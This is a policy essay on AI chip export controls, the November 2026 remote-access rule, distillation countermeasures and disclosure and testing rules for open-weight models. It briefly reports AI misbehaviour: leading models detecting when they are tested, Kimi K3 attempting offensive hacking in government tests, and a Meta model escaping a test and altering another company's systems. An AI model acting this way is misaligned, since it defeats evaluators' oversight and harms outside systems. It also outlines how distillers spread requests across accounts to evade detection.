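Controls on chips, remote computing and distillation each apply to somebody a government or company can stop. A factory has to make chips and a carrier has to deliver them, so officials can count them and seize them at a border. Few countries can make the machines that produce chips. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in that industry, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A developer that rents chips has a supplier who knows how many it is using. A developer that distils a closed model has to send its requests through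 accounts with the company that provides it. Anyone can copy published weights without a factory, a supplier or an account.

### What chip controls have achieved

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek still released R1 in January 2025. Gomes concludes that chip controls and access restrictions alone are not enough to prevent highly capable models.

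R1 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800 chip, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025). Nvidia designed the H800 for China to fall just within the original limits. DeepSeek reportedly trained an earlier model on chips it had stockpiled before the controls began. So R1 mainly shows that the first rules had a gap, and that chips keep working for years after a government stops their sale.

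Kimi K3 is a better test because it came out almost three years after that gap in the controls closed. By Raschka's measure, its lag behind closed models at release was about five weeks shorter than R1's. The controls have not visibly lengthened the lag, though they may have kept it from disappearing. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, blames China's trouble with chipmaking equipment for its weaker chips, lagging models and dependence on foreign cloud computing.

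Some restricted chips reach China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 is built, on 2,048 chips. One smuggling network could therefore equip a serious laboratory, if all its chips went there.

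A more recent case involves much larger amounts. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, though only some of the chips may have gone to China.

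China also buys a lot of chips legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began judging applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers the H200, so exporters can now apply to sell China a chip that people were recently smuggling.

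### The accusations about Kimi K3

Days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, claimed that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell range, which includes the GB300, to Chinese companies. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

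Different rules apply to acquiring the servers and to using somebody else's. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a site outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But renting time on chips that a Thai company owned may well have been lawful in July. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

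Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China, responded that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His response does not settle whether Moonshot did what Kratsios said.

Most of K3's abilities must have come from somewhere other than Fable. Training a model of K3's size takes months, and Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for only about 19 days before Moonshot unveiled K3: three in June, before the government's order, and the rest in July. But 19 days would have been enough to collect material for the last stage of training, when developers teach a model how to work through problems.

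### How closed developers resist distillation

In 2025 DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into several smaller models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, a competitor could buy 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each for $200,000, which is trivial next to the cost of developing a leading model. If the competitor spread the work over 1,000 accounts and 20 days, each account would send 40 requests a day, fewer than a busy programmer sends.

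Closed developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions that cover a subject methodically. They check who new customers are, limit how much each can use and refuse service in some countries. Several also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. Gomes also lists watermarking, which leaves a statistical trace in the answers that might show up in a model trained on them. A watermark can help prove copying, but perhaps only after the copier has published its weights.

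These measures have drawbacks for honest customers. Identity checks put some people off, and users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning have less to judge its answer by. Hiding the reasoning also makes closed models harder for outsiders to examine, which is already the main complaint about them.

A competitor copying a model can lose its accounts and still buy access through a reseller, which mixes many customers' requests together so that the developer can't tell who sent them. It can also distil an open-weight model, which nobody can stop. But a weaker model is less useful to copy, so measures against distillation might slow a competitor even if they only make it switch to one. There is no good public estimate of the delay.

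### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting chips remotely remained the largest lawful way around the chip controls until the Commerce Department restricted it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

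The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. American export law treats suppliers who deliberately avoid finding out as if they knew. The rule doesn't forbid renting computing outright.

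Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so setting up a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid the rule. The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that buys chips to serve Malaysian banks needs a licence if it then decides to rent them to Moonshot. The rule still applies if the chips are built into foreign-made servers.

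The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it calculates with. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or a few hundred Blackwell chips.

A data centre just under the limit still has a lot of computing power. It could have trained DeepSeek V3 in five months, since the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same score as H100s. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters for each token as V3, so training it on the same amount of text would take over a year. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to the next very large model but not to small ones, including those that fit on a gaming PC, which are the hardest to contain after release.

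Suppliers must count data centres together if they share work and data as a single system. This makes it hard to avoid the limit by splitting one training run between several sites. But a developer that only wants to answer customers' requests can do so from many unconnected sites, each below the limit. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

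A second part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the department may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

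Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are also exempt. The chips that run these systems can also train language models, so somebody will have to check what a large Chinese customer is using them for.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Much of the computing that Chinese developers rent abroad may therefore continue until then.

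The same rule formally deleted the January 2025 export control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, so deleting it changes little. But American export policy now focuses almost entirely on the inputs used to build a model.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Kommersant's *США ограничат удаленный доступ Китая к ИИ-чипам* (2026). Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did not condone using links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

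### Moonshot's search for computing power

Moonshot is the most revealing case because it needed more chips just as the rule arrived. In July the company wanted more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a planned successor to K3 that would be significantly larger, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

By early November Moonshot was looking to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report cited in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). That was more than twenty times what the rule would soon allow without a licence. American law did not yet restrict such deals (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to run its models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's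 *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

A few days later Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold 256 chips, enough to run 32 copies of K3 but far too few to train K4 in a reasonable time.

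In the week the Commerce Department announced the rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two people who spoke to the news site The Information for *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If they are right, the rule changed a leading developer's plans within days. Moonshot won't necessarily have less computing power next year, because it might find a supplier that gets a licence or one that doesn't check who its customers are.

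The controls may make Chinese models weaker while giving their developers more reason to publish them. If a developer is short of chips for its own service, as Moonshot was in July, publishing lets American and European cloud companies run its model on chips that the developer isn't allowed to use.

### Whether these controls also hide activity

Critics of a ban on open weights can make much the same argument against chip controls. Gomes quotes Sastry and colleagues, who expected people cut off from chips to smuggle them, use uncontrolled ones or rent computing through the cloud, all of which have happened. They also expected people to make do later with larger numbers of weaker chips. A shift to Chinese-made chips would be the hardest to reverse, because the United States can't threaten to withhold chips it doesn't supply.

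Some of this displacement does reduce visibility. Smugglers falsify the paperwork that would show where chips went, and front companies conceal who is renting computing power. American officials can see little of the training done on Chinese chips in China.

The remote access rule, by contrast, makes offshore computing easier to track when companies comply. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese customers must now identify who is using their computers, and that suppliers must investigate direct and indirect ownership. Before November, a data centre in Malaysia could rent out thousands of chips without telling any American official who the customer was. Even if many operators evade the rule, officials will probably know more about offshore computing than they did.

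Officials could learn still more from the chips. A US Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to check that they stay where they should. Gomes would go further by having chips produce a verifiable record of large training runs and limiting how much unrecorded work they could do. Neither measure would cover chips already in China that lack these features, and the second would give someone considerable power over what people run on their own computers.

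Hidden training also matters less than hidden use, at least for models that their developers later publish. If Moonshot trained K4 on smuggled chips and then released the weights, AISI could still test what the model can do, as it did with K3. A ban on hosting would hide some of what people do with a model, and use is closer to the harm than training is. Chip controls could make a secret state model somewhat harder to detect if they pushed China to build more of its own computing, but they would also make such a model harder to train.

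### Compared with a ban on use

Controls on computing probably slow new Chinese open-weight models more than an American ban on using them would. An American company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own servers gives Moonshot attention and perhaps some licence income, but no chips. If the United States banned that use, Moonshot would lose some customers and prestige but could carry on training. If Moonshot can't get 8,000 Blackwell chips, it may have to train a smaller model or wait.

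Just Security accepts that export controls can buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. For safety, though, buying time is most of what a control is supposed to do, and these controls may not buy much. Amazon's Ergo was only about twelve weeks behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Even if the controls stopped Chinese progress completely, an American company could publish a model as good as today's Kimi early next year, and the November rule would not prevent it.

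The controls are also easy to abandon. The Trump administration dropped the previous worldwide chip rule before it took effect, and the new one is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A developer deciding whether to spend heavily on Chinese chips has to guess whether the new rule will still be in place after the next summit.

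None of these controls affects the models that are already public. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro will run just as well on an American server even if Moonshot never gets another Nvidia chip, and other people can keep fine-tuning them with far less computing power than the rule restricts.

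## Disclosure and testing rules as an alternative to a ban

Controls on chips may slow a developer down, but they don't provide information about the models it publishes. Opponents of a ban often want rules that would provide it. The main proposals are to require developers to test their models and publish the results, to release the riskiest models in stages, to have hosting platforms track modified copies, and to build checks into AI chips. Some rules of this kind already exist, mostly for developers.

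### Test results before release

The simplest rule would make developers test a model before publishing its weights and disclose what they found, or pay a fine. *Beyond the Binary* points out that without such a rule, one company can do hardly any testing and then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

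The tests have to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer may not have been good, but a developer that reports only how often its finished model refuses such questions has disclosed very little.

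Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and simulating the ways an attacker might tamper with them. Developers should test again after any material change, such as one to the training data or the model's tools. Even careful tests can give misleading results, because leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Such testing is expensive, and few universities could match the computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its tests of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues therefore propose that models well behind the best need only simplified testing.

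Publishing every result would also be unwise, since a list of the biology tasks a model does best would help an attacker choose a model. A regulator could receive the full results while the public receives a summary. Once the weights are released, other researchers can check that summary with their own tests.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a few trusted people get a model first and everyone else gets it later, if at all. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In their scheme, developers publish the weights of green-zone models, restrict access to yellow-zone models, for example by offering them only through an API while testing continues, and suspend the release of red-zone models. The limits are stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones.

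Z.ai, which co-wrote the guide, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is encouraging, since GLM-5.3 later led the open-weight models on hacking tests. But Z.ai can drop the policy at any time, and because the weights were eventually published, the stages only gave defenders some time to prepare.

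The guide also suggests letting approved users download the weights. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them with approved researchers, so access through the developer's own servers looks much safer. A fine for skipping a stage would come after the weights were already public, so it would have to be large enough to deter developers from skipping one.

### Duties on hosting platforms

Developers can't track a model after release, so some proposals place duties on the platforms that store and run it. A platform might have to record which model each upload is based on, keep the original warnings attached, verify uploaders' identities and report serious incidents.

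Derivative models often lose the original's use restrictions when people re-upload them. Researchers can sometimes identify a model's parent from its weights, or embed in the weights a watermark that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort, but the methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

Tracking would work best against the few uploaders who post many uncensored models and aren't hiding. But the platform also has to act on what it learns, and Hugging Face mostly hasn't.

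A site that stores models can track downloads but not how the models are used, so its incident reports would mostly repeat what victims and researchers told it. Regulators would learn far more by requiring cloud companies to report serious misuse. Those reports would also provide the missing figures on how often these companies catch people misusing models.

Gomes would add legal liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence, and treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a medical chatbot built on a modified Qwen could therefore be liable, while a hobbyist who gives away an uncensored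 Qwen probably would not be.

### Verification built into chips

Gomes's main proposal would build the checks into hardware. It draws on a design called FlexHEG, which would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. That second processor could certify that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or its data.

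Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only as registered instances, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- Chips would check in with an authority at regular intervals, or lose some of their abilities.

Older chips, which lack these features, would keep working for years. Gomes replies that governments also phased out leaded petrol gradually. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips made before the requirement would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But they could still run many of the models published in the meantime.

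For military systems and others that cannot check in online, Gomes proposes periodically renewed licences that the chip can verify by itself.

The scheme would also depend on very few companies, since Nvidia designs most leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Relying on so few companies makes the scheme easier to start, but whoever controls the checks could use them to spy on research, hurt a competitor or cut off political opponents. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any restriction, giving independent auditors a log of every action, and letting the rules expire unless governments renew them. These are sensible precautions, but a government that controls the manufacturer might ignore them.

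The proposal is also hard to apply to open-weight models. If a model runs only as a registered instance, people can't freely copy and run it, which is most of what makes a model open-weight. Recording large training runs avoids this problem, but removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that it would never appear in the records. Gomes makes the same criticism of the EU's rules.

The hardware isn't ready either. Most of today's secure computing environments protect ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips normally used for AI, which ran models about twelve times faster on average in one set of tests cited by Gomes.

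### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules, and they apply to developers anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU. These developers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, explains that the Act excuses open-source developers from some of this paperwork. Open-source developers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

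The European Commission's guidelines exclude open-weight models from the exemption if their licences restrict use once a company has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.

The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

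Rough arithmetic suggests which open-weight models this covers. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time and would cross the threshold at 16 trillion tokens, and it was probably trained on at least that many. A 30-billion-parameter model for a gaming PC would need more than 55 trillion tokens to cross it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only those it knows about.

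People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing used for the original training, which is far more than removing safeguards requires. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot".

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of an open-weight model so far.

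The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply. The French company Mistral, known for its open-weight models, signed it. Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

### California and China

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires disclosure but has no equivalent rule against releasing such models.

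California's SB 53 covers developers of open and closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release one, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies. But a company that truthfully reports that its model is dangerous, and follows its own framework, can still publish the weights.

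The threshold in California's law is ten times the EU's. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, so the law probably doesn't cover the strongest open-weight models.

China's main AI rules, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company with a chatbot that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, who can suspend the service if it breaks the rules. The assessment deals largely with content, including political content. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the rules put less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as unexpected behaviour.

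These rules do not apply to a developer that publishes weights without running a public service in China. Webster describes the controls on domestic services as unusually well developed, especially for censorship and monitoring. They let the Chinese state see much of the ordinary use at home, but not what a foreigner does with a downloaded copy. The registration that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in October 2026 goes further because it applies to the release itself.

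### The American review

In July 2024 NTIA, an agency within the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI* quotes the department's conclusion that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA also wanted the government to standardise testing and, "if appropriate", compel audits.

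The advice depended on someone collecting evidence, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that required leading developers to report to the government. No general federal testing requirement has replaced it.

The voluntary review that the White House presented in August 2026 is the nearest substitute for a ban. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define the state-of-the-art closed models it covers. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

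The exemption for open models can produce odd results. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt that version from review under the reported rules. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights feared the exemption would lead customers to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

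Officials had kept the option of including open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to add them once they matched the leading models. There seems to have been no public confirmation since.

American companies may not feel free to refuse a review, which MacCarthy calls "voluntary in name only" because the government could respond with export controls. Chinese developers have less reason to cooperate. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

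The government's September accord with AI companies has not clearly closed the gap either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

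In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments mentions open weights, though the auditors may still look at open models, since Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI publish some. Amazon, which publishes Ergo, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

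### Who could ignore these rules

Critics say that foreigners would ignore a ban and that a ban would hide how people use AI. Disclosure rules should be judged on the same two points.

| Rule | Does it cover open-weight models? | Penalty | Could a foreign developer ignore it? | Does it reveal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with lighter duties below the systemic-risk threshold | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | Not legally, but perhaps in practice if it has no business in the EU | Only through incident reports |
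| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Up to $1 million per violation | The same, for California | Only through incident reports |
| China's 2023 rules | Only inside public services in China | Suspension of the service | Yes, if it offers no service there | Yes, for those services |
| US voluntary review | Reportedly not | None stated | Yes | No |
| September accord | The dated commitments don't mention them | None stated | Yes, unless it signs | No |
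| Platform duties (proposal) | Yes | Depends on the law | Yes, by using a foreign platform | Only if cloud companies must report |
| Checks in chips (proposal) | Yes, on new chips | The chip loses some abilities | Only with chips that lack the checks | Very little, since they mostly record training |

An anonymous person who uploads an uncensored model can ignore rules for developers as easily as a ban. Foreign companies have more to lose by disobeying. Moonshot, for example, sells subscriptions abroad and has looked for chips in Europe, so a dispute with the EU could hurt its business. It would also give up much less under a testing rule than under a ban, because it could usually still publish its models. If Moonshot refused to comply, AISI could test the weights itself, but only after their release.

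The rules do less well on the second test. Of the four things an outsider might want to see, they mostly reveal the developer's testing. Platform duties would also help show how a model spreads, but none of the rules shows what somebody does with a model on a private machine. Disclosure therefore doesn't fix the loss of visibility that critics expect from a ban, though it doesn't add to it. In the earlier break-even calculation, a pure disclosure rule would leave the chance of catching a harmful project roughly unchanged and would persuade very few people to abandon one.

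### What happens when a model fails

The main objection to relying on disclosure is that a test achieves little if the developer may publish a model that fails. Moonshot published Kimi K3 after the model had attempted offensive hacking in government tests. This broke no testing rule, because no government had set a standard that the model had to meet. MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them "to have any teeth".

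One reply is that publishing test results does some good by itself. A company with a bad result has to explain it to customers, and perhaps later to a court. The result also warns defenders: if testers report that a coming model can break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals can update the software before the weights are released. This reply is reasonable for computer security, provided the hospitals act, but weak for biology, where a warning might mainly tell an attacker which model to download.

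A better answer is to combine disclosure with a restriction based on what a model can do. Developers of the most capable models would give the weights to an independent tester, who would tamper with them as an attacker might. The regulator would publish a summary of the results. Most models would pass, and their developers could release them with the results attached. If tampering pushed a model past a fixed limit, such as one on help with biological weapons, its developer could offer the model only through a monitored service. If a foreign developer published such a model anyway, platforms and cloud companies subject to the law would have to refuse to host it.

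This arrangement would hide much less than a blanket ban. Ordinary users would keep nearly all open-weight models and could often use the restricted ones through an API, so few would have a reason to move to an unmonitored host. People who want the dangerous ability without supervision would be the most likely to move. If the developer of a restricted model obeyed the rules, these people would have no published copy to run. If a foreign developer published such a model, the rule on hosts would slow large-scale misuse but would not stop someone with suitable hardware from running it.

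Testers will still make mistakes, and a model that passes may become dangerous later because somebody finds a better way to fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model later moves into the red zone, only measures outside the model, such as better defences, can help. This is a good reason to set the limit somewhat below the unacceptable level. The limit could rise as defences improve, for example once companies that sell DNA check all their orders.

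A government could also abuse the power to block models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, describes the secret American review as a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan objects to burying oversight in the national security agencies and co-sponsors a bill to put it in a civilian-led federal framework. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of abuse. The EU comes closest to the combined approach, since the Commission can demand test results and require a developer to withdraw a model. However, it can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

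### What the two sides still disagree about

Many people on both sides would let developers publish most models but have them withhold a few. MacCarthy and Amodei both reject a blanket ban, and Gomes accepts some limits on extreme capabilities. Even Z.ai, which is known for publishing weights, calls in its own guide for suspending some releases.

Z.ai and Amodei disagree more about who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Z.ai's guide leaves the decision to the model's developer, and Z.ai has an obvious interest in the answer. Amodei would leave it to a government advised by outside testers, and his company competes with the models that the government might block.

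The proposals also differ on who has the burden of proof. The Commerce Department's 2024 advice was not to restrict model weights until there was enough evidence of added risk. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Both rules lead to the same decision if a model is harmless or obviously dangerous. But when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new model that nobody has had time to attack, the first rule would allow publication and the second would not.
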